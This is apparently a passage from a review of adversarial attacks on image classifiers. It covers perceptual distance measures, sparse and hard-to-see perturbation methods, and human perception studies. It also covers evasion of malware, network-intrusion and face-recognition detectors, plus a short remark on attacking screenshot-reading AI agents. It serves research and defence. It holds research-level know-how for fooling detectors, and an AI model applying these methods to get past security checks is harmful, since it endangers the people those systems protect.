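If a position responds to two patterns with strengths of 3 and 4, scaling gives 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling both responses gives the same scaled numbers, so it adds nothing to the distance. Swapping the responses gives 0.8 and 0.6, a distance of about 0.28 from the original. LPIPS therefore measures changes in the patterns' relative strengths, not their overall strength. The original LPIPS also weights the numbers to fit human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out.

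To test the measure, they showed people on Mechanical Turk an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 judgements on seven kinds of attack. The table shows how often people answered "different":

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 steps) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
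| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG compression data | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Slight warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD, limited by LPIPS | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA, limited by LPIPS | 14% | 27% | 45% |

People called 4.1% of identical pairs different. When LPIPS used AlexNet, its average distance for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the percentage of pairs that people called different. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS matched these percentages better than the L2 norm did.

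The measure was also useful for training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network on a 100-class version of ImageNet against attacks limited by LPIPS. It still classified 32.5% of images correctly when an attacker could use any of the first five attacks in the table, none of which were used in training. Training against L2 attacks instead gave 12.3%, and training against L-infinity attacks 0.5%.

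### Why 0.94 may not carry over

The figure describes averages for whole attacks, so a formula that ranks attacks well by average visibility can still misjudge many individual pictures. The result is also slightly inflated because the researchers chose AlexNet for doing best on these same judgements.

A small speck may alter a network's layers a little or a lot. None of the seven attacks was sparse, so the study doesn't show how either effect would compare with what people see.

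An attack can also exploit the formula's errors. PPGD and LPA, both from Laidlaw and colleagues, use the same three LPIPS limits, yet people noticed LPA's changes roughly two to three times as often as PPGD's. Part of the gap may arise because PPGD's changes stay further below the limit. But an attacker who searches for the most damaging image within a limit will also tend to find images whose changes are more visible than the formula predicts.

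The formula can also overestimate how visible a perturbation is, because it relies on a network and adversarial perturbations are designed to disturb networks. In Sen and colleagues' tests on the macaw, just-noticeable changes to scattered red values moved the last hidden layer of Inception v3 by a distance of 1.8, while just-noticeable PGD noise moved it by 13.6. That measure is cruder than LPIPS, and it used the same network that PGD had attacked. Using a separate network, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with AlexNet, should reduce the problem, but attacks often transfer between networks.

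For similar reasons, a good score on a researcher's own formula is weak evidence that people won't notice a perturbation. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a "human perceptual distance" and reports an average of 44.8 on MNIST for its own attack and 80.3 for JSMA. The ranking is plausible, but only human viewers can confirm it. In a 2025 study, Fazlija and colleagues found that GPT-4o could not replace human viewers either.

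### The case for keeping norms

Norms are easy to work with. Under an L-infinity limit, PGD needs only the signs of the gradient and simple clipping. Under an LPIPS limit, PPGD has to solve a system of equations approximately at each step and then search for an allowed image, which takes more than ten times as many passes through the networks as PGD. (Laidlaw and colleagues' faster training attack avoids most of this cost, but it can exceed the limit.)

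A norm also means the same thing in every paper. A limit of 8/255 doesn't depend on a choice of network, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice those from ResNet-50. Shared definitions let researchers reuse tools. For example, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* presents one family of attacks that works under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity limits.

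Norms also make it possible to prove that a network resists certain perturbations. Suppose a network's margin on an image is 3, and analysis shows that the margin can't fall by more than 10 per unit of L2 distance. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.3 can change the label. Nobody can prove the same for every change that people can't see, because nobody can define that set exactly.

Critics reply that such proofs cover the wrong kinds of changes. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, a personal essay, compares them to searching for a lost key only under the streetlight. Laidlaw and colleagues' results partly support this complaint. Their network trained against L-infinity attacks kept 55.7% accuracy under such attacks but only 4.6% when the attacker warped the image slightly. Borji would drop the norm limit and count as adversarial any change that fools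 the model without altering the picture's true label. This definition includes rotation, blur and visible noise, but someone has to check that the label is still correct.

A norm can still define a fair test without describing human vision, as long as no change within the limit alters what the picture shows. Every wrong label is then a real error, although the test misses invisible changes outside the limit. Limits of 8/255 on photographs seem to meet this condition, since people in Veerabadran and colleagues' study rarely misnamed pictures even at 16/255. An L0 limit on handwritten digits can fail it. The hand-edited digits in Sharif and colleagues' study differed from the originals by an average of about 35 pixels, and people read them as other digits 97% of the time. A network proven never to change its answer within a 35-pixel limit would therefore mislabel many of them.

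## Can a perturbation be both sparse and hard to see?

By some measures, a perturbation can be both sparse and hard to see. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier, the attack GreedyFool succeeds on every image, typically by changing about 1% of the pixels by no more than 2.5 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel values. But researchers have seldom asked people to look at such images. Liu and colleagues note that researchers who claim an attack is stealthy rarely test the claim, and that most of the evidence consists of formulas, machine detectors and sample pictures.

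### Limits that follow the texture

The simplest way to make a sparse attack less visible is to cap the change to every pixel at the same small number. Croce and Hein object that this cap has to be tiny, because people notice almost any variation in a clear sky. Since texture hides changes, they give each pixel its own limit based on how much its surroundings vary. The attack looks for the fewest pixels that change the label, and each colour value it changes must satisfy

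yᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ) · xᵢⱼ, with −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ

xᵢⱼ is the original value of colour j in pixel i, yᵢⱼ is the new value, and κ sets the overall strength. The attack computes one standard deviation over the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and another over the pixel and its neighbours above and below. σ is the square root of the smaller one.

Suppose a grey pixel has a value of 0.5, its left and right neighbours are 0.4 and 0.6, and the column varies more than the row. The smaller standard deviation is 0.08, and σ is its square root, 0.29. With κ = 0.4, the pixel can change by up to 0.057, or about 15 steps. Without the square root, the limit would be about 4 steps. Pixels can't change where σ is zero, which happens in flat areas and on perfectly vertical edges, where the values don't vary from top to bottom. Croce and Hein wanted to rule out changes along these edges because they are easy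 to spot. All three colour channels share the same λ, so a pixel gets lighter or darker but roughly keeps its colour.

They search for the pixels with CornerSearch, a black-box attack that uses the network's logits:

1. Try changing each pixel on its own. The unrestricted version tests eight extreme colours per pixel, and the restricted version tests only the lightest and darkest values allowed.
2. Rank these changes by how much each one favours a wrong class.
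3. Combine changes drawn at random from the top 100, favouring the highest-ranked. The first is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the last.
4. Try 1,000 combinations for each class, then allow one more pixel and repeat.

The local limits make the attack much weaker. On a standard CIFAR-10 network with 88.4% accuracy, unrestricted CornerSearch with 10 pixels left 2.2% of the images correctly classified. With 100 pixels and the local limits, it left 52.4%. A version of PGD₀ with the same limits left 27.6%, but it always changes all 100 pixels, and Croce and Hein found its changes easier to see. Lowering κ made the changes less visible but the attack less successful.

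CornerSearch is slow on large images. The unrestricted version took 3.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 953 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 0.19 and 13 seconds for PGD₀ at a single budget.

Adversarial training against one kind of sparse attack gave little protection against the other. A network trained against the restricted attack classified 62.8% of images correctly under restricted PGD₀, but only 5.6% under unrestricted CornerSearch with 10 pixels.

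Croce and Hein call the restricted changes "imperceivable" based on sample pictures. In one set, two attacks each change 2.7% of a photograph's pixels. The changes are clearly visible with a uniform cap but hard to find with the local limits. They did not test with viewers whether the changes were visible.

### What a tighter limit costs

*GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the local formula with a distortion map, which scores each pixel from 0 to 1 for how visible a change there would be. A neural network, the generator, learns to draw the map. To train it, the software adds random noise of up to 8 steps to the image, with less noise where the score is high. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the noisy image from the original. The generator learns to make the two harder to distinguish, and a small penalty on high scores keeps it from giving every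 pixel a high score.

GreedyFool then attacks in two stages. In the first, it multiplies each pixel's gradient by a weight from the map. The weight is 1 for the quarter of pixels where changes should show least, 0 for the 30% where they should show most, and in between for the rest. The attack selects the pixels with the largest results, changes all the selected pixels along the gradient, and repeats until the label changes. In the second stage, it undoes the smallest pixel changes one by one, as long as the network still misclassifies the image.

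Dong and colleagues ran the attack on the Inception v3 classifier with several caps on the change per value. It fooled the network on every image, so the results show how many extra pixels a tighter cap costs at a fixed success rate:

| Largest change allowed (steps) | Median pixels changed | Share of the image | Pixels × cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 27 | 0.03% | 6,885 |
| 100 | 41 | 0.05% | 4,100 |
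| 10 | 222.5 | 0.25% | 2,225 |
| 5 | 472 | 0.53% | 2,360 |
| 2.5 | 1,121 | 1.25% | 2,803 |

Tightening the cap from 255 steps to 10 makes it about 25 times smaller, but the attack needs only eight times as many pixels. Tightening it further, from 10 steps to 2.5, makes it four times smaller and requires five times as many pixels.

If every pixel had the same gradient and the network were linear, the last column would be constant. It falls at first, probably because few pixels can move by the full 255 steps and because the effect of a large change levels off. It then rises below 10 steps, probably because the attack has used up the most influential pixels and has to add weaker ones. The search settings also affect these values. GreedyFool adds one pixel per round when the cap is 128 steps or more, but adds more under tighter caps to save computation, so it may pick them less precisely.

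With a fixed number of pixels, a tighter cap on how much each pixel can change lowers the success rate. When GreedyFool could change up to 200 pixels, it succeeded on 94.6% of images with a cap of 255 intensity steps, 88.3% with a cap of 100 and 47.2% with a cap of 10.

Some images needed many more changed pixels than the median. At a cap of 10 steps, they raised the mean to 552 pixels, about two and a half times the median. The attack took an average of 5.3 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 8.4 for SparseFool and 3.2 for PGD₀.

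At a cap of 10 steps, using the distortion map raised the median number of changed pixels from 161 to 222.5. But it also made the altered images harder to detect. A network trained to separate them from clean images was 67.9% accurate, down from 75.4% without the map, where guessing would give 50%. At a cap of 2.5 steps, its accuracy was exactly 50%.

Dong and colleagues test invisibility only with these detectors. They argue that small perturbations already escape the human eye easily and that escaping machines is harder. But a low detection rate in these tests doesn't show that people would miss the changes, because detectors respond to different things than people do. A second detector, built to find messages hidden in image files, caught 99.4% of images in which BIM had changed most pixels by a single step, but only 74.4% of images with SparseFool's full-range changes, which the researchers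 call obvious to a human.

### Hard limits and penalties

Another approach puts both aims into the attack's objective. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) uses a penalty for sparsity and a hard limit for strength:

minimise f(x + δ) + λ · (number of changed groups), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here f is the loss for the attacker's target label, and λ sets the penalty for each changed group. A group can be the three colours of one pixel or a block of neighbouring pixels. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) had already used blocks, to make it easier to see which parts of an image mattered for the network's prediction.

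*SAIF* (2022) uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which, unlike PGD₀, never leaves the allowed set. At each step, the algorithm finds the best extreme point of the set and moves part of the way towards it. If the absolute changes can sum to at most 0.4, each extreme point is a change of 0.4 to a single value.

The four-pixel image from before has the gradient (4, −2, 2, −1). The best extreme point brightens the first pixel by 0.4, and a half step towards it gives a change of +0.2. If the second pixel then has the steepest gradient, another half step leaves changes of +0.1 and −0.2. Their sizes add up to 0.3, still within the limit, and two steps have changed only two values. An earlier attack used the same algorithm but limited only the largest change, so its perturbations were dense.

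ATOS, the attack from *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, uses a penalty for each aim:

minimise loss + λₛ · (smoothed count of changed groups) + λ∞ · (smoothed largest change)

The count works much like the one in σ-zero. A group whose squared changes add up to s adds 1 − exp(−s/2σ²) to the count, where σ is a setting that shrinks during the attack. At σ = 0.1, a single change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.05 as only 0.12. At σ = 0.025, the change of 0.05 counts as 0.86. The attack can therefore start with many small changes but has to drop most of them as σ shrinks. Rounding to the 256 levels of an image file then removes the smallest changes.

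The other penalty pushes almost entirely on the largest changes. A change 0.001 smaller than the largest is pushed about 1/22,000 as hard. Once the attack has reduced the largest change, the penalty pushes mainly on the next largest.

The table shows the results of the version that counts pixels, with and without the second penalty. It needed only to produce any wrong label, and it succeeded on every image:

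| Network | Pixels, no penalty on strength | Seconds | Pixels, with penalty | Average largest change (steps) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 6 | 0.03 | 48 | 8 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 98 | 5.5 | 739 | 5 | 29.0 |
| ImageNet, ViT (a transformer) | 211 | 2.5 | 459 | 5 | 8.2 |

Limiting the perturbation's strength meant changing about eight times as many pixels on the first two networks, but only about twice as many on the transformer. The two versions also used different settings, so the penalty may not account for the whole increase.

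When its largest change, averaged across images, was similar to that of ATOS, a capped PGD₀ needed 1,497 pixels on ResNet152 and 1,368 on the transformer. This comparison slightly favours ATOS, because its largest change could vary from image to image, while PGD₀ kept to nearly the same cap on every image.

Group-sparse attacks keep their changes close together. On ResNet152, with no limit on strength, the group version of ATOS fooled the network on every image by changing 666 pixels in 6.1 seconds. GSE, an earlier group-sparse attack, succeeded on 98.4% of images by changing 558 pixels in 5.1 seconds. GSE's changes were more spread out, touching 1,392 overlapping eight-by-eight windows compared with 998 for ATOS. Across three networks and two kinds of goal, each attack changed fewer pixels in three of the six comparisons, although GSE reached 100% success in only one.

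Adding the penalty on strength raised the number of pixels that the group version of ATOS changed on ResNet152 to 1,342, and the largest change averaged about 7 steps. The method in *Structured Adversarial Attack* changed 9,324 pixels, and its largest change averaged about 9 steps. Grouping may make the changes more visible, because the eye adds up light over neighbouring pixels. The ATOS paper also says that scattered changes help with invisibility, and it presents groups mainly as a way to show which regions the network relies on.

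The paper calls almost all of its group perturbations imperceptible because the largest pixel change averages below 0.03 for the easiest target and below 0.07 for the hardest, but it doesn't test this with viewers. A change of 0.07 is about 18 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. In the study by Sen and colleagues, people noticed some kinds of change well below that strength and others only well above it, so the largest change alone isn't enough to tell whether a perturbation is visible.

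### Hiding changes in complex regions, with viewers

*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* did test its method on people. Its attack, the entropy-based iterative method (EbIM), runs BIM only in visually complex parts of the image. It measures complexity by local entropy:

S = −Σ p · log p

Each p is the share of nearby pixels with a given shade of grey. The entropy is zero if all those pixels have the same shade, and it rises as the number of shades grows and their shares become more equal. EbIM changes a pixel only if its local entropy exceeds 4.2.

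This restriction makes the attack harder. In one demonstration, the researchers attacked the same picture using different maps of how strongly each pixel could change. The attack took 14 rounds when the average strength was 43% of the full amount, and 86 rounds when it was 4%. The altered pixels also needed larger changes at 4%.

The researchers altered 80 ImageNet photographs with each attack until Inception v3 was 99% certain of the chosen wrong label. They then showed 35 people 240 pairs of images, giving them five seconds per pair. A third of the pairs contained two copies of the original, a third the original and a BIM version, and a third the original and an EbIM version. Participants said whether the two images were identical.

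On average, people called the EbIM pairs identical more than half the time and the BIM pairs less than half the time, a very large difference (Cohen's d = 2.29). This is good evidence that moving the changes into complex areas of an image makes them harder to see.

Participants called an EbIM image and its original identical significantly less often than they did two truly identical images, so they noticed at least some of the changes. This result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that people don't perceive EbIM images as different from the originals. According to the paper, EbIM can also leave visible marks around strong edges.

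Unlike GreedyFool, EbIM doesn't try to keep the number of changed pixels small, and it can change every pixel in the complex regions. The EbIM study therefore supports Croce and Hein's choice of where to change pixels, but it doesn't show whether people would notice the changes their attack makes.

### Letting people choose the images

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, use people's judgements to guide the attack directly. Their black-box search, CMA-ES, draws a set of candidate images at random, keeps the best few, and shifts the next draw towards them. This requires only picking the best candidates, not measuring how much better they are. So the software discards the images that don't fool the network and asks a person to pick those that look most like the original. They report that an attack needs only about ten such questions.

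Salamati and colleagues first checked whether people agree about which images look most similar. Twenty students and researchers saw an original CIFAR-10 picture or traffic sign with up to 20 altered versions, all of which fooled the network, and picked the five that looked closest to the original. The team reports that the choices were consistent across participants and could differ from a ranking by the L1 norm.

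But people can choose the five pictures closest to the original without mistaking any of them for it, since they would choose five even if all 20 were obviously altered. The researchers call some of their results indistinguishable from the originals, but showing this would require a test like the one for EbIM, with identical pairs mixed in. The method also has no term for sparsity, so people may prefer images in which many pixels have changed a little.

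### Comparing attacks at equal success

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with comparing visibility at a fixed cap. It studies transfer attacks, where the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and uses it against others. At the usual cap of 16 steps, stronger transfer attacks fool more networks but look worse, so it seems that an attack must become more visible to be more successful.

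Suppose, though, that a weak attack needs a cap of 16 steps to fool 60% of networks and a strong one needs only 8. The strong attack looks worse when both use 16 steps, but it can reach 60% with much smaller changes. When Dai and colleagues varied the cap from 2 to 32 steps and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks scored better on almost all of the image-quality measures. One attack improves on another in the Pareto sense if it looks better at the same success rate or succeeds more often at the same visual quality.

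Their own method, ST, adds a penalty on the largest change to the usual cap:

minimise −loss + λ‖δ‖∞, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The penalty discourages changes from piling up at the cap, which reportedly causes coloured speckles and rings around edges. ST keeps a second list of numbers, one for each colour value, that grow where the changes are large and reduce those changes in the next round. It leaves the rest of the attack as it is, so it can be added to many existing attacks with almost no extra running time.

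ST was tested on 1,000 images with seven attacks, each run for ten rounds. At a cap of 16 steps, it improved the LPIPS distance from the original by an average of 17% and NIQE, a score for how natural a picture looks on its own, by 14%. Success rates, averaged over eight networks, stayed the same or rose. Those eight include the network used to compute the perturbation, so the average isn't purely a measure of transfer.

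ST doesn't limit the number of changed pixels, so its perturbations can be dense, and the result doesn't show that an attack can be both sparse and hard to see. Dai and colleagues also judge visibility by formulas. Their comparison at equal success rates is still useful for sparse attacks, because a method that looks less visible at a fixed number of pixels may fool fewer networks.

### Large changes that may be hard to see

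Some researchers do the opposite and allow large changes to most of the image, as long as the changes are smooth or close in colour. Salamati and colleagues tried this after finding that pixel noise averaging only 4% made a stop sign look fuzzy. They darkened the red, green and blue of the whole picture by separate amounts, which leaves its shapes intact. On CIFAR-10, both methods fooled the network on every image, with an average change of 17% for darkening and 1% for pixel noise.

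Other attacks measure colour differences in a way closer to human vision. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) works in CIELAB, a colour system designed so that the distance between two colours matches how different they look. It also limits changes to texture. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that replaces the L2 norm with CIEDE2000, a formula for perceived colour difference. According to the survey, perturbations can then have a larger norm and remain imperceptible. The larger perturbations make the network more confident in the wrong label and help the attack transfer to other networks.

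An attack can also shift or rotate the image slightly instead of recolouring pixels one by one. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) combined several kinds of attack and found that the network made far more mistakes at the same level of distortion, measured by formulas such as LPIPS and SSIM.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) moves only the colour information. It claims that the differences are almost imperceptible, and compares its images with those from stAdv, an earlier attack that moves pixels, using both formulas and an experiment with people.

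In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, however, viewers easily spotted all three colour-based attacks, although these had to fool an adversarially trained network.

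## When does visibility matter in attacks on security systems?

Visibility matters to an attacker only if somebody looks at the input and can act on what they see. Malware detectors process lists of program features and network monitors process traffic records, so neither involves an image that a person could inspect. People may be watching when a system recognises faces or road signs, but they usually see the altered object without the original beside it.

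Gilmer and colleagues made this a complaint about the whole field. They argue that most papers on defences assumed an attacker who is handed an image and may change it only slightly, without naming anyone who really works under those rules. They want researchers to give at least one realistic case for whatever limits they impose. In their own cases, the attacker usually needs much less than an imperceptible change:

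| Case | Who sees or hears the input | What the attacker has to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal stream of a boxing match | Viewers who want the attack to work | The fight has to be watchable |
| Compromising photograph posted to harass someone | Bystanders | The victim has to be recognisable |
| Hidden command to a voice assistant | Someone in the room | The sound must not arouse suspicion |
| Malware | Nobody | The program has to keep working |

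Even the voice-assistant case assumes that someone is listening and that the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind a spoken confirmation probably doesn't mind an odd noise before it either. Gilmer and colleagues call their cases sketches and don't claim to know all the relevant facts about each system.

### Malware that still has to run

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) adapted JSMA to Android malware. It used DREBIN, a collection of about 129,000 apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. Each app is represented as a list of 545,333 zeros and ones, each recording whether the app has a certain feature, such as permission to use the camera.

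There are only two classes, benign and malicious, so the attack doesn't need JSMA's full scoring formula. It uses the gradient to find the missing feature that should raise the "benign" probability most if added, and changes that feature's entry from 0 to 1. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the detector classifies the app as benign or the attack has added 20 features.

The attack never removes a feature, because that could break the app. It only adds features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. Each addition takes one extra line in that file and, according to the researchers, doesn't interfere with how the app works.

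Twenty features are only 0.004% of all possible features, but the average malicious app has just 62, so adding 20 gives it about a third more.

The researchers trained dozens of networks and attacked the malware that each had classified correctly. The attack succeeded on 35% to 84% of these samples, depending on the network, and added 10.5 to 17.8 features on average. The researchers summarize the success rate as 60% to 80%, which leaves out the extremes. That is lower than JSMA's 97% on handwritten digits, where it could make more changes and didn't have to keep a program working.

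These success rates are for altered feature lists. Grosse and colleagues argue that an attacker could edit a real app to match. That is plausible for lines in a manifest, but their argument is weaker evidence than a rebuilt app that installs, runs and gets past the detector. They also built the detectors themselves, because they knew of no mature, publicly available one that used neural networks.

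*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, notes that attackers can use gradients on features taken from a file only if they can make the resulting changes in a real file.

The result also depends heavily on the data. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) repeated the method with a limit of 25 changes. The attack evaded detection 33% of the time on a reduced version of DREBIN, with an average of 1.89 changes, and 100% of the time on another dataset, with an average of 13.57.

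Detectors that used fewer features were easier to fool. When Grosse and colleagues trained networks only on manifest features, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%, probably because the detector then relied entirely on the part of the app that the attack can edit. Retraining on attacked samples helped most networks, and defensive distillation helped a little.

### Traffic that still has to arrive

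An intrusion detection system looks for attacks in network traffic. Many experiments use NSL-KDD, an old public dataset with 41 features per record, such as the protocol and the number of bytes sent. To feed a record to a neural network, researchers convert each category into several numbers. The protocol has three possible values, so TCP becomes (1, 0, 0), UDP becomes (0, 1, 0) and ICMP becomes (0, 0, 1).

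FGSM with a cap of 0.1 can turn (1, 0, 0), the encoding for TCP, into (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). The neural network can process these values, but a real connection can't be partly TCP. A dense perturbation that would be invisible in a photograph can therefore produce a traffic record that could never occur.

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) identified which NSL-KDD features an attacker could change. Changing the protocol, the service or the connection's status flag would stop the traffic from working. The attacker can raise the number of bytes sent by inserting empty packets, but lowering it safely takes expert knowledge of the content. After conversion to numbers, the attacker could change only 29 of about 120 features, and the researchers allowed only increases.

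These limits don't necessarily protect the detector. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) tested a version of JSMA on intrusion data and found that changing only three features sometimes made the model misclassify more than 80% of the test inputs. Across the intrusion experiments, an average of 73% of the altered inputs also fooled other models of the same type. In *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (2019), an attack on another deep-learning detector needed to change only 1.38 features per packet on average.

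The NSL-KDD results come from altering records in a dataset, not live traffic. Changing only a few features could still break real traffic, because one wrong address is enough to send a packet to the wrong place.

*Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a systematic review, describes a comparison that comes closer to testing this. FGSM and BIM altered every feature, including the hardware (MAC) and IP addresses that networks use to deliver packets. A selective version of the sign attack by Gómez and colleagues changed only the payload, the data that a packet carries. The review reports that packets altered this way reached their destination because the devices along the way could still read them. FGSM was the fastest, and the selective attack was faster than BIM because it had fewer features to clip.

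Here, the choice of features matters more than their number or the size of the changes. The selective attack works because it leaves the addresses alone, and it could change much of the payload without anyone seeing it.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues brought together university and industry researchers to compare academic attacks with what happens in practice. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they couldn't identify a single attacker who computed gradients to craft a real attack, a finding they summed up as "Real attackers don't compute gradients."

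*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade intrusion detection. It explains that this would be difficult because outsiders can't read a deployed model's parameters, the systems aren't built to answer their queries, and the features constrain one another. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are easier and, on this view, more practical.

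The evidence has limits. An attacker who did use gradients would have little reason to announce it, and a defender who finds an altered file may not be able to tell how the attacker chose the changes. *A No-Defense Defense* also uses the low practical risk to argue against expensive defences, so its assessment of that risk may not be impartial.

An attacker without gradients can still do harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested an attack called GCG, which uses the gradient to shortlist changes and then runs the model to find the best one, much as GRS does for pixels. The paper acknowledges that a real attacker might instead use fuzzing, trying random changes and keeping those that help. This kind of search can be very effective on images, where Sparse-RS used it to beat several gradient attacks. But it requires many queries to the model, which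 a deployed detector may not allow.

### Glasses, beards and stickers

An attacker standing in front of a camera can't adjust individual pixels in the image of their face. *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) describes an earlier white-box attack in which people fooled a face-recognition system by wearing printed spectacle frames. The frames were visible, but glasses are ordinary to wear. The frames changed a small, connected part of the image by as much as the printed pattern required.

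*Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* proposes a black-box alternative, in which the attacker adds features such as a beard, marks or make-up. The goal is again a face that doesn't arouse suspicion. Looking different from the day before matters only if somebody present knows the attacker.

Zhong and Liu give stickers on road signs as a reason to study sparse attacks. Drivers can see a sticker on a stop sign, but they can still read the sign and may take the sticker for graffiti. Faint noise is harder to see, but it would be a poor choice because a camera views the sign from changing distances and in changing light, and may not record the noise.

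Gilmer and colleagues suggest asking, in cases like this, whether the attacker has an easier way to reach the goal without causing a labelling error. Someone who wants cars to drive past a stop sign could cover it or take it down. A sticker has one advantage, which is that human drivers would still stop and might not report anything wrong. The sticker can therefore be visible, as long as people don't find it suspicious.

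### How visible are attacks on face photographs?

Some people want to alter their own photographs so that face-recognition systems can't identify them. This is one of the few practical uses for a nearly imperceptible change, because the person has the original and wants the picture to keep its quality.

*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) tests four attacks on 500 pairs of photographs. The target system turns each face into a list of numbers and matches two faces if the L2 distance between their lists is below 1.14. Each attack alters one photograph of a matching pair until the distance reaches that threshold.

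They then tested people on Mechanical Turk. Each participant first saw an unaltered face and a strongly attacked one, so they knew what to look for. They then judged ten single images as altered or unaltered, or said that they couldn't tell. Eleven people judged each image, and the majority answer counted. The table shows the results at the lowest and highest limits that the study used for all four attacks:

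| Attack | Success, limit 12 | Majority correct, limit 12 | Success, limit 20 | Majority correct, limit 20 | Average L2 size, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 85.2% | 47% | 99.8% | 60% | 5.9 |
| Bandits | 89.2% | 42% | 99.8% | 54% | 6.7 |
| SimBA | 40.6% | 56% | 97.8% | 59% | 4.8 |
| Square | 85.8% | 71% | 99.8% | 97% | 15.0 |

The "majority correct" columns include correct answers about unaltered faces as well as altered ones, so they are not detection rates. The researchers treat 50% as guessing, but scores can fall below that because "couldn't tell" never counts as correct.

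Square was easy to spot because its perturbations were large. It uses its full allowance on every image, while NES and Bandits stop as soon as they succeed. When the researchers let NES make perturbations with an average size of 9.1, the majority was correct on 82% of images. For Square, the majority was correct on 71% at a size of 8.5 and 60% at 10.0, so Square doesn't seem to be more visible than NES at a similar size.

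Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that no attack succeeded every time while escaping human notice, which is well supported for NES and Square but uncertain for Bandits. NES first reached 100% success at a limit of 25, where the majority was correct on 68% of images. The researchers didn't test the other attacks beyond a limit of 20, where Bandits failed on only one of the 500 pairs and the majority was correct on 54% of images. With 100 images per test, that 54% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so people could have been guessing or could have had a modest ability to spot the changes.

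The faces that people judged correctly most often tended to be brightly lit and show a lot of skin. Smooth skin has little texture to mask noise. The study doesn't include the number of pixels each attack changed.

### When a person makes the final decision

A visible perturbation can make an attack fail if a person checks the input in time to intervene. A guard beside a face-recognition camera can stop someone in strange glasses even if the system has let that person through. A moderator can remove a picture that an automatic filter has passed. In such cases, the specks from a sparse attack are a disadvantage to the attacker, because the reviewer may wonder where they came from.

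A reviewer rarely has the original image for comparison, so the altered one only has to look unsuspicious. People also make many mistakes when they judge images without the original. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 photographs, ten of which are altered, and flags 60% of the altered ones and 5% of the clean ones. The reviewer catches six attacks but also flags about 500 clean photographs. An organisation can't act on every flag, and a reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may stop looking carefully.

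A fake login page can face both kinds of inspection, because it has to get past a filter that may compare its appearance with that of the real site and also convince the victim. The victim sees only the fake page, so they may not notice a slightly wrong colour in the logo, but bright specks might make the page look broken.

An AI agent that acts on screenshots may work unattended, in which case the attacker gains nothing by hiding the perturbation from people. Visibility matters if a user has to approve each action, but only if the user looks at the same screenshot as the agent and not just at the agent's description of the proposed action.

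### Detecting what people miss

Software can also look for signs that people can't see. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test whole batches of images instead of judging each one separately. Their method compares an incoming batch with a set of images known to be clean:

1. Run both sets through the classifier and record the outputs of its second-to-last layer.
2. Measure how widely the outputs are spread in each set.
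3. Add random noise to every image many times, and measure how much its outputs vary. Attacked images often lie close to the boundary between two classes, so their outputs should be less stable.
4. Combine the differences between the two sets into one score.
5. Mix the clean and incoming images, divide them at random into two new groups, and compute the score again. Repeat this many times.
6. Raise an alarm if the original score is higher than 95% of the scores from the random groups.

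If the incoming images are clean and similar to the reference images, the original grouping is just another random one, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

The method detected nearly every batch of CIFAR-10 images attacked with Sparse-PGD, whether the attack changed 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels (a test power of about 1.0). It measures how the classifier responds rather than searching for bright specks, so it also works on dense noise. On a CIFAR-10 network, it detected nearly 80% of batches attacked with PGD at a cap of only 1/255. Participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study rarely noticed changes even twice that size.

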